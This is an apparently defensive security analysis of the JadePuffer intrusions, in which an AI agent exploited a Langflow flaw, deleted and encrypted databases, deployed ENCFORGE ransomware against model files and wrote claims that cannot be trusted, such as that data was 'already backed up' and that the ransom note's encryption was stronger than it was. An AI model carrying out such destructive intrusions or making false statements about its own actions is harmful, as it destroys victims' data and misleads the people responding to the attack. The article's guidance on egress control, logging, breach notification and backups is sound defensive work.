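The suspicion of a large theft is based on one code comment. Before deleting the databases in the first intrusion, the agent wrote that the data was "already backed up to" an outside server. Clark says this server's address appears nowhere else in the captured payloads and there is no evidence of a backup. A copy of the report saved on July 3 already contains that caveat, so it was not a later correction. Yet the same report lists the address as an "Exfil / staging server", and CyberScoop quotes Clark on "the staging server used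 for the stolen data". Someone who read only the list or the interview would think Sysdig had confirmed the theft.

Sysdig found no evidence of data theft, but that finding covers only one route. If the agent had copied the databases through the Langflow server, the captured payloads would probably show it. The operator also had the root password, and the MySQL server accepted connections from the internet, so the operator could have copied everything from another machine, perhaps weeks earlier. The operator could then have mentioned that copy in the agent's instructions, which Sysdig can't see. No published evidence supports this explanation, but only the victim's records could rule it out. The Decoder's *JADEPUFFER is the first agentic ransomware operation* notes that the victim has not confirmed Sysdig's account.

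In the second intrusion, Clark saw no exfiltration and no website for publishing stolen files. The ransomware also had no network functions, so it couldn't send files itself, but the agent could have sent them with any download tool on the Langflow server. The record of the agent's session is therefore better evidence of whether data was stolen.

Some press accounts treat theft as fact. Riley (2026), in *AI agent exploits Langflow in first fully autonomous ransomware attack*, calls AI keys, cloud logins and wallet keys a "haul", but Clark lists them as things the agent searched for and doesn't say which it found. Penta Security's *Ransomware Without Hands on the Keyboard* says the agent exfiltrated a file of valid production keys. Clark says only that the file contained a pair of access keys, which may have been bait. SC Media's *1st ‘agentic ransomware’ JADEPUFFER invades database at machine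 speed* is more careful and warns that the model's own assertions can be false.

### Why the agent's claim is weak evidence

A language model writes comments to fit the surrounding code, and a claim that the data was saved fits naturally above a command that deletes it. The code runs even if the comment is false. The agent may have planned to copy the data and never done so, or tried and failed without detecting the failure.

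The agent's ransom note contained other doubtful statements. It probably overstated the strength of the encryption, and it said that customer data and personal information had been encrypted, but the script Clark prints encrypts only the Nacos settings. The count of 1,342 settings in the revised note seems to have been right, and the agent could have got that number from the database. Responders can therefore check whether the agent had just received a result that supports its statement. The published payloads show no such result for its statement about the backup.

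The ransom note is also some evidence against a theft. As printed, it doesn't mention a copy of the data or threaten to publish one. An extortionist holding a company's customer records would normally say so, especially when the victim might have backups and so no reason to pay for a decryption key.

Criminals' deliberate statements are no easier to check. TechNadu reports that Instructure, the company behind the Canvas learning platform, paid the ShinyHunters group and received confirmation that the group had deleted the stolen data. Nobody outside the group can verify the deletion. Commands are better evidence than comments, and Clark had the commands that requested the tables in the database theft of May 10, 2026.

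### Reading a password is enough to steal it

Stealing a password requires moving much less data than stealing a customer database. In the first intrusion, the agent's script saved the credentials file on the Langflow server, then printed up to 3,000 characters of it. Clark says the keys appeared in full on the attacker's terminal, so Penta Security can fairly call the file's contents "exfiltrated", even though Clark describes no upload.

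An agent that sends its commands from outside generally can't read a file without receiving the text, so whatever it has read has already left the server. Deleting the JadePuffer agent's temporary copy of Langflow's database therefore had no effect on what the agent had already read, though Clark doesn't say how much that was.

In the second intrusion, the agent's later scripts deliberately caused errors and put their results in the error messages, which Langflow returned to the sender. To a firewall, each reply would have looked like an ordinary response to a web request, so the owner shouldn't wait for proof of theft before replacing the server's credentials.

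### How to restrict outbound traffic

Egress control means setting rules on which outside destinations a server may contact. Clark recommends it to keep a compromised server from sending beacons or reaching outside databases and staging servers, but doesn't explain how to set it up. For a Langflow server, the work could go as follows:

1. Record the server's outbound connections for two weeks, including at least one software update. The list will probably contain an AI provider, a database, a file store and a source of updates.
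2. Block all other outbound traffic. Many cloud firewalls allow all of it until the owner changes the setting, as AWS's security groups do. The rule belongs in the cloud network, because an attacker who gains root on the server can switch off the server's own firewall. It also has to cover IPv6, the newer address system, which owners often forget.
3. Send the permitted web traffic through a proxy, a separate machine that makes connections on the server's behalf. Ordinary firewall rules use numerical addresses, which large providers change often. A proxy can check the name of the site instead, and should look up that name's address itself. The server can then reach only the proxy and a few internal services.
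4. Have the proxy log the time, the site's name and the number of bytes sent in each direction. With encrypted traffic, it can see the name but not the content. Some proxies can decrypt the traffic, but then every key and prompt passes through the proxy in readable form, which makes it another valuable target.
5. Restrict name lookups. An attacker can put stolen text at the front of a web address and ask for its location, and the company's own lookup service will pass the text on to the attacker's. The server should be able to look up only the names on its list. On AWS, security groups don't filter requests to Amazon's built-in lookup service, so the owner needs a separate product, DNS Firewall.
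6. Test the rules from inside the application's container. Connections to an unlisted name and to a bare numerical address should both fail, and so should a lookup of an unlisted name.

JadePuffer's beacon and its ransomware download both used IP addresses rather than domain names, so restricting DNS lookups alone would not have stopped either. The table shows what the full set of rules would have done.

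| Connection | Would the rules stop it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Beacon from the Langflow server every 30 minutes | Yes | The attacker's server would not be on the list |
| Langflow server to the separate MySQL server | Yes, unless the owner had listed that database | Langflow opened the connection |
| Ransomware download in the second intrusion | Yes, unless the owner had allowed all of Google's addresses | The file was on a server in Google's cloud |
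| Upload to the claimed backup server | Yes, if the machine sending the data had these rules | The sending machine would have to open the connection |
| Commands to Langflow, with results in the replies | No | The attacker opened the connection |
| Outside attacker reading the MySQL server directly | No | The attacker opened the connection |

The second row matters most for the first intrusion because egress control on the Langflow server could have cut the agent off from the database before it encrypted or deleted anything. But the operator could have run the database commands from another machine instead.

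The last row shows the easiest way a thief could have copied the databases. A firewall that lets an outsider connect to MySQL also lets out the replies, which contain the data. Outbound rules on the database server normally won't prevent this, so the owner has to restrict who can connect.

### Traffic that gets past the rules

The server that held the ransomware in the second intrusion was in Google's cloud, where anyone can rent a machine. A company whose flows use Google's Gemini models might allow connections to every Google address, which would include the attacker's server. That server used port 9191, so a rule that permitted only port 443, the standard port for encrypted web traffic, would have blocked it. But an attacker can easily switch to port 443, so it is safer to allow only the specific domain names that Langflow needs.

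Filtering by domain name isn't enough for cloud storage, because customers of the same provider often share one web address. A proxy that checks only the name may not be able to tell the company's own storage from an attacker's. The company can restrict access in the cloud provider's settings instead. On AWS, for example, a policy on the network's private connection to storage can block access to other customers' accounts.

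Attackers can also send stolen data out through many addresses. BreachCache, an unofficial collection of breach summaries, describes an intrusion by the extortion group World Leaks in which two servers sent out data through more than 6,900 Cloudflare addresses on port 443. Many legitimate websites use Cloudflare, so a company can't sensibly block all of its addresses.

Replies from Langflow are harder to control because users need them. The owner can log the size of each reply and raise an alert when the function that checks code returns more than a few kilobytes, since its normal answers should be short. Stealing 200 GB in pieces of 3,000 characters would take about 67 million requests, or about two years at one request a second. A large theft by this route would therefore show up as very large replies or a very large number of them, but the theft of a single password would not.

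### Deciding whether data left

Several of the necessary logs are off by default, and an owner can't create them after an attack. Existing logs may be deleted automatically within weeks, so the first job is to copy them to a place the attacker can't reach.

The owner then has to choose the period to examine. For JadePuffer's victim, that period should start well before late June, because nobody knows how long the operator had held the root password. The owner also needs a list of the databases and files the attacker could read, with the size of each, to know how large a transfer to look for.

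| Record | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Network flow records | How many bytes went from one address to another, and when | What the data was, or which account requested it |
| Outbound proxy log | The name of each outside site and the amount sent to it | Data in replies to connections that outsiders opened |
| Database query log | Which tables someone read, and from which account | What the reader did with the data; anything after an attacker with root switched the log off |
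| Storage access log | Which files an account fetched, and usually their size | Where the files went next, or reads made directly from the disk |
| Langflow's web log | The time and size of each reply | What the reply contained |

Flow records are the best place to start because they cover every program on the server. The owner adds up everything the server sent to outside addresses each hour, including replies, and compares the totals with those from a normal week. Attackers can compress a database before sending it, so the transfer may be much smaller than the original.

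The next step is to check the query log for commands that read whole tables around the time of any unusual transfer. Such a command doesn't prove theft by itself, because MySQL's general query log records commands but not how many rows they returned. The encryption step in the first intrusion, for example, would appear there as a command that read every Nacos setting, even though MySQL encrypted the settings internally and didn't send them anywhere.

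An owner without a query log may still be able to detect a large transfer from MySQL's `Bytes_sent` counter, which totals the data sent to all clients since the server last started. Many monitoring tools save this number every minute or so, and copying a large database would appear as a steep rise. Cloud providers also charge for outbound traffic, so an unexplained transfer can show up on the bill.

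If the query log shows that someone read entire tables and the flow records show a transfer of about the right size soon afterwards, the owner can be fairly sure that data was stolen. Complete flow records with no such transfer are good evidence that nobody copied a large database in the period they cover. Missing records don't support either conclusion, though companies are often tempted to treat them as reassuring.

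### How a 200 GB theft would look

Suppose an attacker copies 200 GB from a server over a 1-gigabit-per-second connection. At eight bits per byte, that is 1,600 gigabits, which takes 1,600 seconds (26 minutes 40 seconds) at full speed. The table compares this with other ways to take the same data. Its figures exclude the small amount of data that network protocols add.

| Method | Time needed | What the flow records would contain |
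|---|---|---|
| Full speed to one address | 26 min 40 s | About 27 one-minute records of 7.5 GB, or three or four ten-minute records of up to 75 GB |
| Full speed, compressed to 50 GB first | 6 min 40 s | About seven one-minute records of up to 7.5 GB |
| Slowed to 10 megabits per second | 44 h 27 min | About 2,670 one-minute records of 75 MB |
| Full speed, spread evenly over 6,900 addresses | 26 min 40 s | At least 6,900 records, with about 29 MB for each address |

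An alert on any record above 1 GB would catch the first two thefts and miss the others. An alert on the server's daily total would catch all four, as long as the server normally sends much less than 50 GB a day. A nightly backup to cloud storage might look like the first row, so the owner has to exclude known backups by destination.

If the attacker had connected directly to MySQL, the records would list port 3306 on the database server as the source of the traffic, so a search limited to connections the server opened would miss all 200 GB.

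A company can use flow records to rule out the theft of a large database, but they are almost useless for detecting a small theft, such as that of a password. The 3,000 characters that the agent's script could print would fit in about three network packets. Some systems record only one packet in a thousand to save time, so they would have about a 0.3% chance of recording any of the three. Even a complete flow record would show only a reply of a few kilobytes, much like any other.

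### What to assume and report

When the records are incomplete, the victim should plan as if the attacker has copied everything within reach. It should replace credentials, warn people whose data could be used against them, and prepare for the attacker to make demands under threat of publishing the data. Legal duties may apply even if the victim later shows that no data left its systems.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines a personal data breach to include the destruction or loss of personal data as well as unauthorised access to it. The names of some databases that JadePuffer's agent deleted suggest they held customer and user records. Sysdig hasn't said where the victim is, but if the GDPR applies, the deletion alone counts as a breach, whether or not the supposed backup exists.

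Article 33 of the GDPR requires the company responsible for the data to notify its regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. If the company doesn't have all the facts by then, it can send them in stages. Article 34 also requires it to tell the people affected, without undue delay, when the risk to them is high. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring notice to regulators only for high-risk breaches, so a company should check which version is in force.

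Some malware can edit logs. According to guidelines on examples of breach notification from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, a company therefore can't treat the absence of a log entry as proof that nobody took the data unless it also kept copies of its logs on a central log server.

The United States has no single breach law for all companies, but its federal rule for health data, the HIPAA Breach Notification Rule, covers cases where an organisation is unsure whether information was compromised. An organisation subject to the rule must presume that unauthorised access to unsecured health information is a breach unless it can demonstrate a low probability that the information was compromised. Its assessment must consider how sensitive the information was, who gained access, whether that person actually acquired or viewed it, and how far the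 organisation has reduced the risk. Without that evidence, it must notify the people affected without unreasonable delay and no later than 60 days after discovering the breach. The US health department's ransomware guidance adds that an attacker who encrypts health information has acquired it, because they have taken control of it.

Whichever law applies, the company should state in its notice what it checked. "We found no evidence of theft" can mean that complete records showed nothing unusual or that there were no records at all. A company in the position of JadePuffer's victim could say that an attacker deleted its customer databases, that the attacker's code referred to a copy, and that its traffic records show no large transfer after a certain date. It should also disclose that it has no records from before that date.

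## Recovering data and keeping the attacker out

The owner has to restore the data and keep the attacker from getting back in, whether or not the attacker kept a copy. Paying the ransom in the first intrusion might not have recovered the data, because the operator may never have had a decryption key to sell.

### Why paying was unlikely to help

The script that encrypted the Nacos settings displayed its random key once without saving or sending it, so Clark concludes that paying the ransom could not have helped. The agent deleted the other databases without encrypting them, so no key could bring them back.

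Clark's reasoning has a gap. The agent corrected its mistakes by reading its programs' output, so it probably received the key as well. If the operator's software recorded the session, the recording may contain the key. A victim could hardly have relied on this, since the operator would have had to find the key and hand it over.

The victim could not decrypt the data without the key, which is far too long to guess. WatchGuard goes further than Clark and mistakenly writes that the encryption algorithm itself makes the data unrecoverable. The agent used AES, a standard method that anyone with the key can reverse, and MySQL has a built-in function for doing so.

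### Where the key may have survived

The script created the key as it ran, so the captured payload doesn't contain it. But the script put the key into the command it sent to MySQL. According to MySQL's manual, such keys travel in readable form unless the connection uses SSL encryption, and they appear in any log that records the command. MySQL is designed to keep passwords out of its logs, but *Prevent logging of encryption functions* (van Eeden, 2014) reported that it didn't do the same for AES keys, and MySQL's staff confirmed the report.

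| Where to look | Would it contain the key? | How likely is it to exist? |
|---|---|---|
| General query log | Yes | Off by default |
| Slow query log | Only if the command took longer than a set limit | Off by default, and 1,342 settings would probably encrypt too quickly |
| Binary log, row format | No, unless the owner had chosen to add the original commands | On by default in current versions |
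| Binary log, statement format | Yes | Not the default in current versions |
| Recorded network traffic | Yes, if the connection was unencrypted | Few companies record full traffic |
| Output recorded on the Langflow server | Yes | Sysdig may have it |

If the owner had turned on the general query log, it is the best place to look. According to MySQL's *The General Query Log*, the log records every SQL statement that clients send.

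MySQL's binary log records changes to its data. In row format, it stores the changed rows, and in statement format, it stores the commands. Under MySQL's rules for the type of command the agent used, a row-format log would contain the encrypted settings but not the key. MySQL also has a mixed format, but the manual is unclear about how it would handle this command. One page says that MySQL would log it as written, while another says that AES commands are unsafe to log that way.

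The Langflow server may be a more promising place to look for the key. Clark quotes output from the attacker's programs at several points, including the response to the forged Nacos token. If Sysdig also recorded the encryption script's output, it has the key, but Clark doesn't say whether anyone checked.

Even with the key, the victim could recover only part of what it lost. The script put the encrypted settings in a new table, which held their contents and three identifying fields but not the other columns or past versions. Recovery also requires that this table still exists. It may have survived, because it was in a database called `nacos`, and the part of the deletion list that Clark prints includes only `nacos-2.3.2`.

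Clark has given good reasons not to pay the ransom, but hasn't shown that the settings were lost for good. Judging from how MySQL works, they may be recoverable, though nobody has reported finding the key.

### Restoring a database from backups and logs

Restoring from a backup is much more likely to recover the data than trying to find a lost encryption key. MySQL's *Point-in-Time Recovery Using Event Positions* explains how to undo the deletion of a table. The owner restores the last full backup, finds the deletion command in the binary log, and replays the log from the end of the backup to just before that command. The manual advises choosing the start and end of the replay by position in the log, because choosing by time is more likely to miss changes.

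After the first intrusion, replaying the log up to the deletion of the tables would have recreated the attacker's Nacos account, because the agent added it before deleting them. The owner could stop the replay at the attacker's first change, but would then lose any legitimate changes made after it. It is usually better to replay the legitimate changes and skip the attacker's. Log entries include the number of the connection that ran each command, which helps to tell them apart.

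The owner can also use the binary log to undo some deletions without a backup. Clark writes that the agent first deleted individual rows and later whole databases. With the default settings that MySQL describes for version 8.4, the log keeps the full contents of each individually deleted row. For a deleted table or database, it records only the command, so the owner needs a backup or a log that goes back to when the table was created.

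MySQL deletes binary log files after 30 days by default, so if the last full backup is older than that, the log won't cover every change made since. The files are also normally in the same directory as the data, according to MySQL's *Point-in-Time Recovery Using Binary Log*, and an attacker with root can delete them there. Clark shows no command that deleted them, so the victim's logs may have survived if logging was on.

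MySQL's example shows why the log files need to be copied elsewhere. A server has a full backup from Sunday at 1 p.m. and fails on Wednesday at 8 a.m. The owner can recover nearly everything if the log files were copied, but otherwise loses 67 hours of changes.

Before trying to recover data, the owner should copy the whole disk, because normal use may overwrite deleted files that a specialist could still recover. Programs that use Nacos usually keep a local copy of the settings they last fetched, so some of the 1,342 settings may still have been on the machines running those programs.

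### What ENCFORGE does

ENCFORGE, the ransomware from the second intrusion, targets files instead of database tables. Clark found roughly 180 file types on its list, including the main formats for model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), such as `.safetensors`, `.gguf` and `.pt`. The list also includes `.faiss` files, which are vector indexes that let an application search documents by meaning, and `.parquet` and `.tfrecord` files, which hold training data. The operator can add more types for each attack.

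The program first stops other programs that have the files open. It then encrypts parts of each file, which is faster than encrypting all of it, and adds `.locked` to the name. It also leaves a ransom note. If something interrupts it, it can resume without encrypting the same file twice.

ENCFORGE encrypts its AES key with a public key, as most professional ransomware does, so the operator can decrypt the files if they kept the matching private key. Clark describes one AES key per run in one place and per-file encryption in another. If each run uses a single key, a copy of the machine's memory taken while ENCFORGE is working might be enough to decrypt all the files, so responders should freeze the machine and copy its memory before shutting it down.

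The note promises a key within 48 hours of contact and threatens to delete it after seven days. Nobody has published a test of whether the operator's decryption works. ZeroFox's *JADEPUFFER and the Arrival of Agentic Ransomware Threats* describes a 2026 case in which a bug introduced by AI made files encrypted by the Sicarii ransomware unrecoverable, even with a working decryptor. Mistakes can also help victims, as when the FunkSec group handled its keys so carelessly that the security company Avast could release a free decryptor. A victim without backups should keep the encrypted files, because someone may find a way to decrypt them later.

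### Can a company restore an encrypted model?

A model is a set of files, so a sound backup restores it exactly as it was. Clark's second report opens with the claim that encrypted model files "cannot be restored after they are wiped", and Infosecurity Magazine put its account of the costs under the heading "Rebuilding Costs Where Backups Do Not Help". Both are wrong as general statements. Later in the same report, Clark discusses restoring models from backups and recommends keeping backups.

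Clark's narrower point is that restoring a backup may lose weeks or months of training done since it was made. This is true only if the company goes that long without a backup. It also applies less to models than to most other data. Unlike a busy database, a finished model usually stays the same until the company replaces it, so even an old backup may be complete.

Clark based the estimate of $75,000 to $500,000 per model on cloud GPU prices for several training runs and the engineers' time. He doesn't give the model's size, the GPU hours or the engineers' pay, so nobody can check the figures, but they are plausible. At an assumed $3 per GPU hour and $100 per engineer hour, $75,000 would pay for 5,000 GPU hours and 600 hours of work, or 15 weeks for one engineer.

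Companies often keep several models on the same storage, and ENCFORGE could encrypt them all in one run. Multiplying Clark's range by three gives $225,000 to $1.5 million for three models, assuming the company has to rebuild each one separately. Models that share training data and code would cost less to rebuild together. The cost could be higher if the attack also destroyed the training data, because the company would have to collect it again.

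The estimate may also be too high for a company with good records, because Clark includes the experiments needed to reach a usable model. A team that saved its code, data and training settings already knows which experiment worked and may need only one run. The settings are the cheapest part of an AI system to back up because they take up almost no space.

With a recent backup, the company has to repeat only the work done since. Suppose each of the three models took 20 weeks to build, with spending spread evenly, and the last backup is a week old. The company then loses a twentieth of the total cost, or $11,250 to $75,000.

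### A backup plan for databases, settings and models

Backups must be kept where the attacker can't reach them. In the first intrusion, the agent opened the MinIO store with a default password. That password normally belongs to MinIO's administrator, so the agent could probably have deleted the backups there, although Clark doesn't report that it did. ENCFORGE also contains code to delete the snapshots that Windows keeps on the same machine.

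An immutable copy is one that nobody can change or delete before a set date. Amazon's storage service offers this as Object Lock, which has two modes. In governance mode, accounts with a special permission can still remove the lock. In compliance mode nobody can, including the account's owner, so it is safer against an attacker who steals an administrator's key. A short lock period is best at first, because a mistake in the settings can leave the owner paying to store data that nobody can delete.

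The backups also need their own credentials, preferably in a separate cloud account. Ideally the backup system pulls the data from the production server, so the server holds no password for the backups. If the server has to send the copies itself, its key should let it add new files but not read, replace or delete old ones.

The table gives a starting plan for a small company.

| What to back up | How often | How to test it |
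|---|---|---|
| MySQL databases | Full copy every night; binary log every few minutes | Restore to an isolated server and compare row counts and recent records |
| Nacos settings | After every change | Start one application with the restored settings |
| Finished models | Once, on release | Compare the file hashes, then run a fixed set of questions |
| Models in training | Every 6 to 24 hours | Resume training for a few minutes |
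| Training data | After every change | Load a sample and count the records |
| Vector indexes | Weekly, or rebuild from the documents | Run some known searches |
| Code, training settings and software versions | After every change | Build the system on an empty machine |

Infonaligy's *JADEPUFFER Ransomware Targets AI Models. Can You Rebuild Yours?* warns that a company with a backup of its model may still be unable to restore the AI service, because the model needs the right software version, settings and indexes to work. The company should therefore test restoring the whole service at least once a year and time the test, because a restoration that takes four days may be too slow even if it works.

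A second database server that copies every change from the first is not a backup, because it repeats the attacker's deletions within seconds. Some backups should go back several months, because an attacker may have been in the system for weeks before anyone noticed, and the newest backups may contain the attacker's changes.

The owner of a model in training must decide how much progress they are willing to lose. Training programs regularly save checkpoints, files from which training can resume, but often on the same machine, where ENCFORGE would encrypt them. Only copies stored elsewhere would therefore limit the loss. The figures below are for a hypothetical training run that costs $2,000 a day and produces 100 GB checkpoints.

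| Time between outside copies | Most work an attack could destroy | Data to upload |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $83 | 2.4 TB a day |
| 6 hours | $500 | 400 GB a day |
| 1 day | $2,000 | 100 GB a day |
| 1 week | $14,000 | 100 GB a week |

Each checkpoint upload takes 13 minutes 20 seconds over a 1-gigabit-per-second connection, so hourly copies are possible. For most companies, a copy every six hours or every day is enough, since more frequent uploads save little. The checkpoint has to include the training program's internal state as well as the weights. Without that state, the company can use the model but can't properly resume training.

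### Why alerts on changed files come late

Clark recommends an alert for large numbers of `.locked` files in folders that hold models. The files it detects are already lost, but software can still save the rest by immediately cutting off access to the storage.

Alerts for mass file changes can miss ransomware in a model folder. These alerts usually count changed files, because an office server holds hundreds of thousands of small ones. Three large models might consist of only 15 files, so an alert that fires at 50 changed files a minute would never go off. In a model folder, the first `.locked` file should trigger an alert.

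Other ransomware may not change file names. *Ransomware shifts to data corruption, Index Engines says* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Index Engines analyzed 1,064 ransomware strains and found that only 18.3% used full encryption. Some strains kept the original file names and timestamps or worked slowly.

Some tools look instead for a rise in entropy, a measure of how random a file's contents look, because encrypted data looks random. In *AI as the Weapon*, Deshpande points out that model files already look fairly random and that ENCFORGE encrypts only parts of them, so checking entropy alone will miss the change. Deshpande works for Druva, a backup company that sells a different detection method, but the technical point is sound.

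Finished models are simpler to check because their files should never change. The owner can set an alert for any attempt to write to them and compare their hashes with a stored list every night. This works whatever the ransomware does to the names or contents, but it doesn't work for databases and training checkpoints, which change all the time.

Preventing the attacker from writing to the model folders is better still. Clark advises limiting which accounts can reach them, but file permissions don't stop an attacker who has escaped from the container and become root on the host. The limit has to come from another machine, such as a storage server that gives the Langflow host read-only access.

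### Keeping the attacker out

Restored data is not safe if the attacker can return, as JadePuffer did. ZeroFox concludes that the operator almost certainly kept access or regained it. Clark's account supports regained access, because the agent came back through the original Langflow flaw. Deleting the scheduled task from the first intrusion would not have kept it out. If Sysdig had left the server open as a decoy for research, that would explain the return, and the case would not be an example of a company failing to remove an attacker.

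On a real company's server, the owner should build a replacement instead of cleaning the old one. To clean a server, someone has to find every change the attacker made, and an attacker with root can hide changes from the tools used to look for them. A replacement avoids most of that search if the owner does the work in this order:

1. Disconnect the old server, keep a copy of its disk and memory as evidence, and revoke every credential it held.
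2. Build the new server from software that was never on the old one. If the attacker could use the Docker socket, replace the host as well as the container, and don't reuse application images stored on it.
3. Install a version of Langflow without the entry flaw or the newer ones, and restrict who can connect. Do this before the server goes online, since an automated attacker may find it within minutes.
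4. Restore data, but not programs or scheduled tasks. Langflow's flows can contain Python code, so somebody should compare them with a copy from before the break-in.
5. Remove accounts that the attacker added. In Nacos, the agent had put its account in one table and its administrator role in another, so the owner should check both. MySQL and Langflow have their own lists of accounts.
6. Issue new credentials, check from outside that strangers can't reach the server, and only then reconnect it to other systems.

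It is best to remove all of the attacker's access at once. If the owner had deleted JadePuffer's scheduled task while the flaw was still open, the operator could have noticed that the beacons had stopped and used the flaw to get back in.

The owner should expect the attacker to try again. The Hacker News notes that an update doesn't revoke credentials the attacker has already stolen, and the attacker may try them for months. Once the owner has revoked them, any attempt to use them is a reliable sign that the attacker is back and should trigger an alert.
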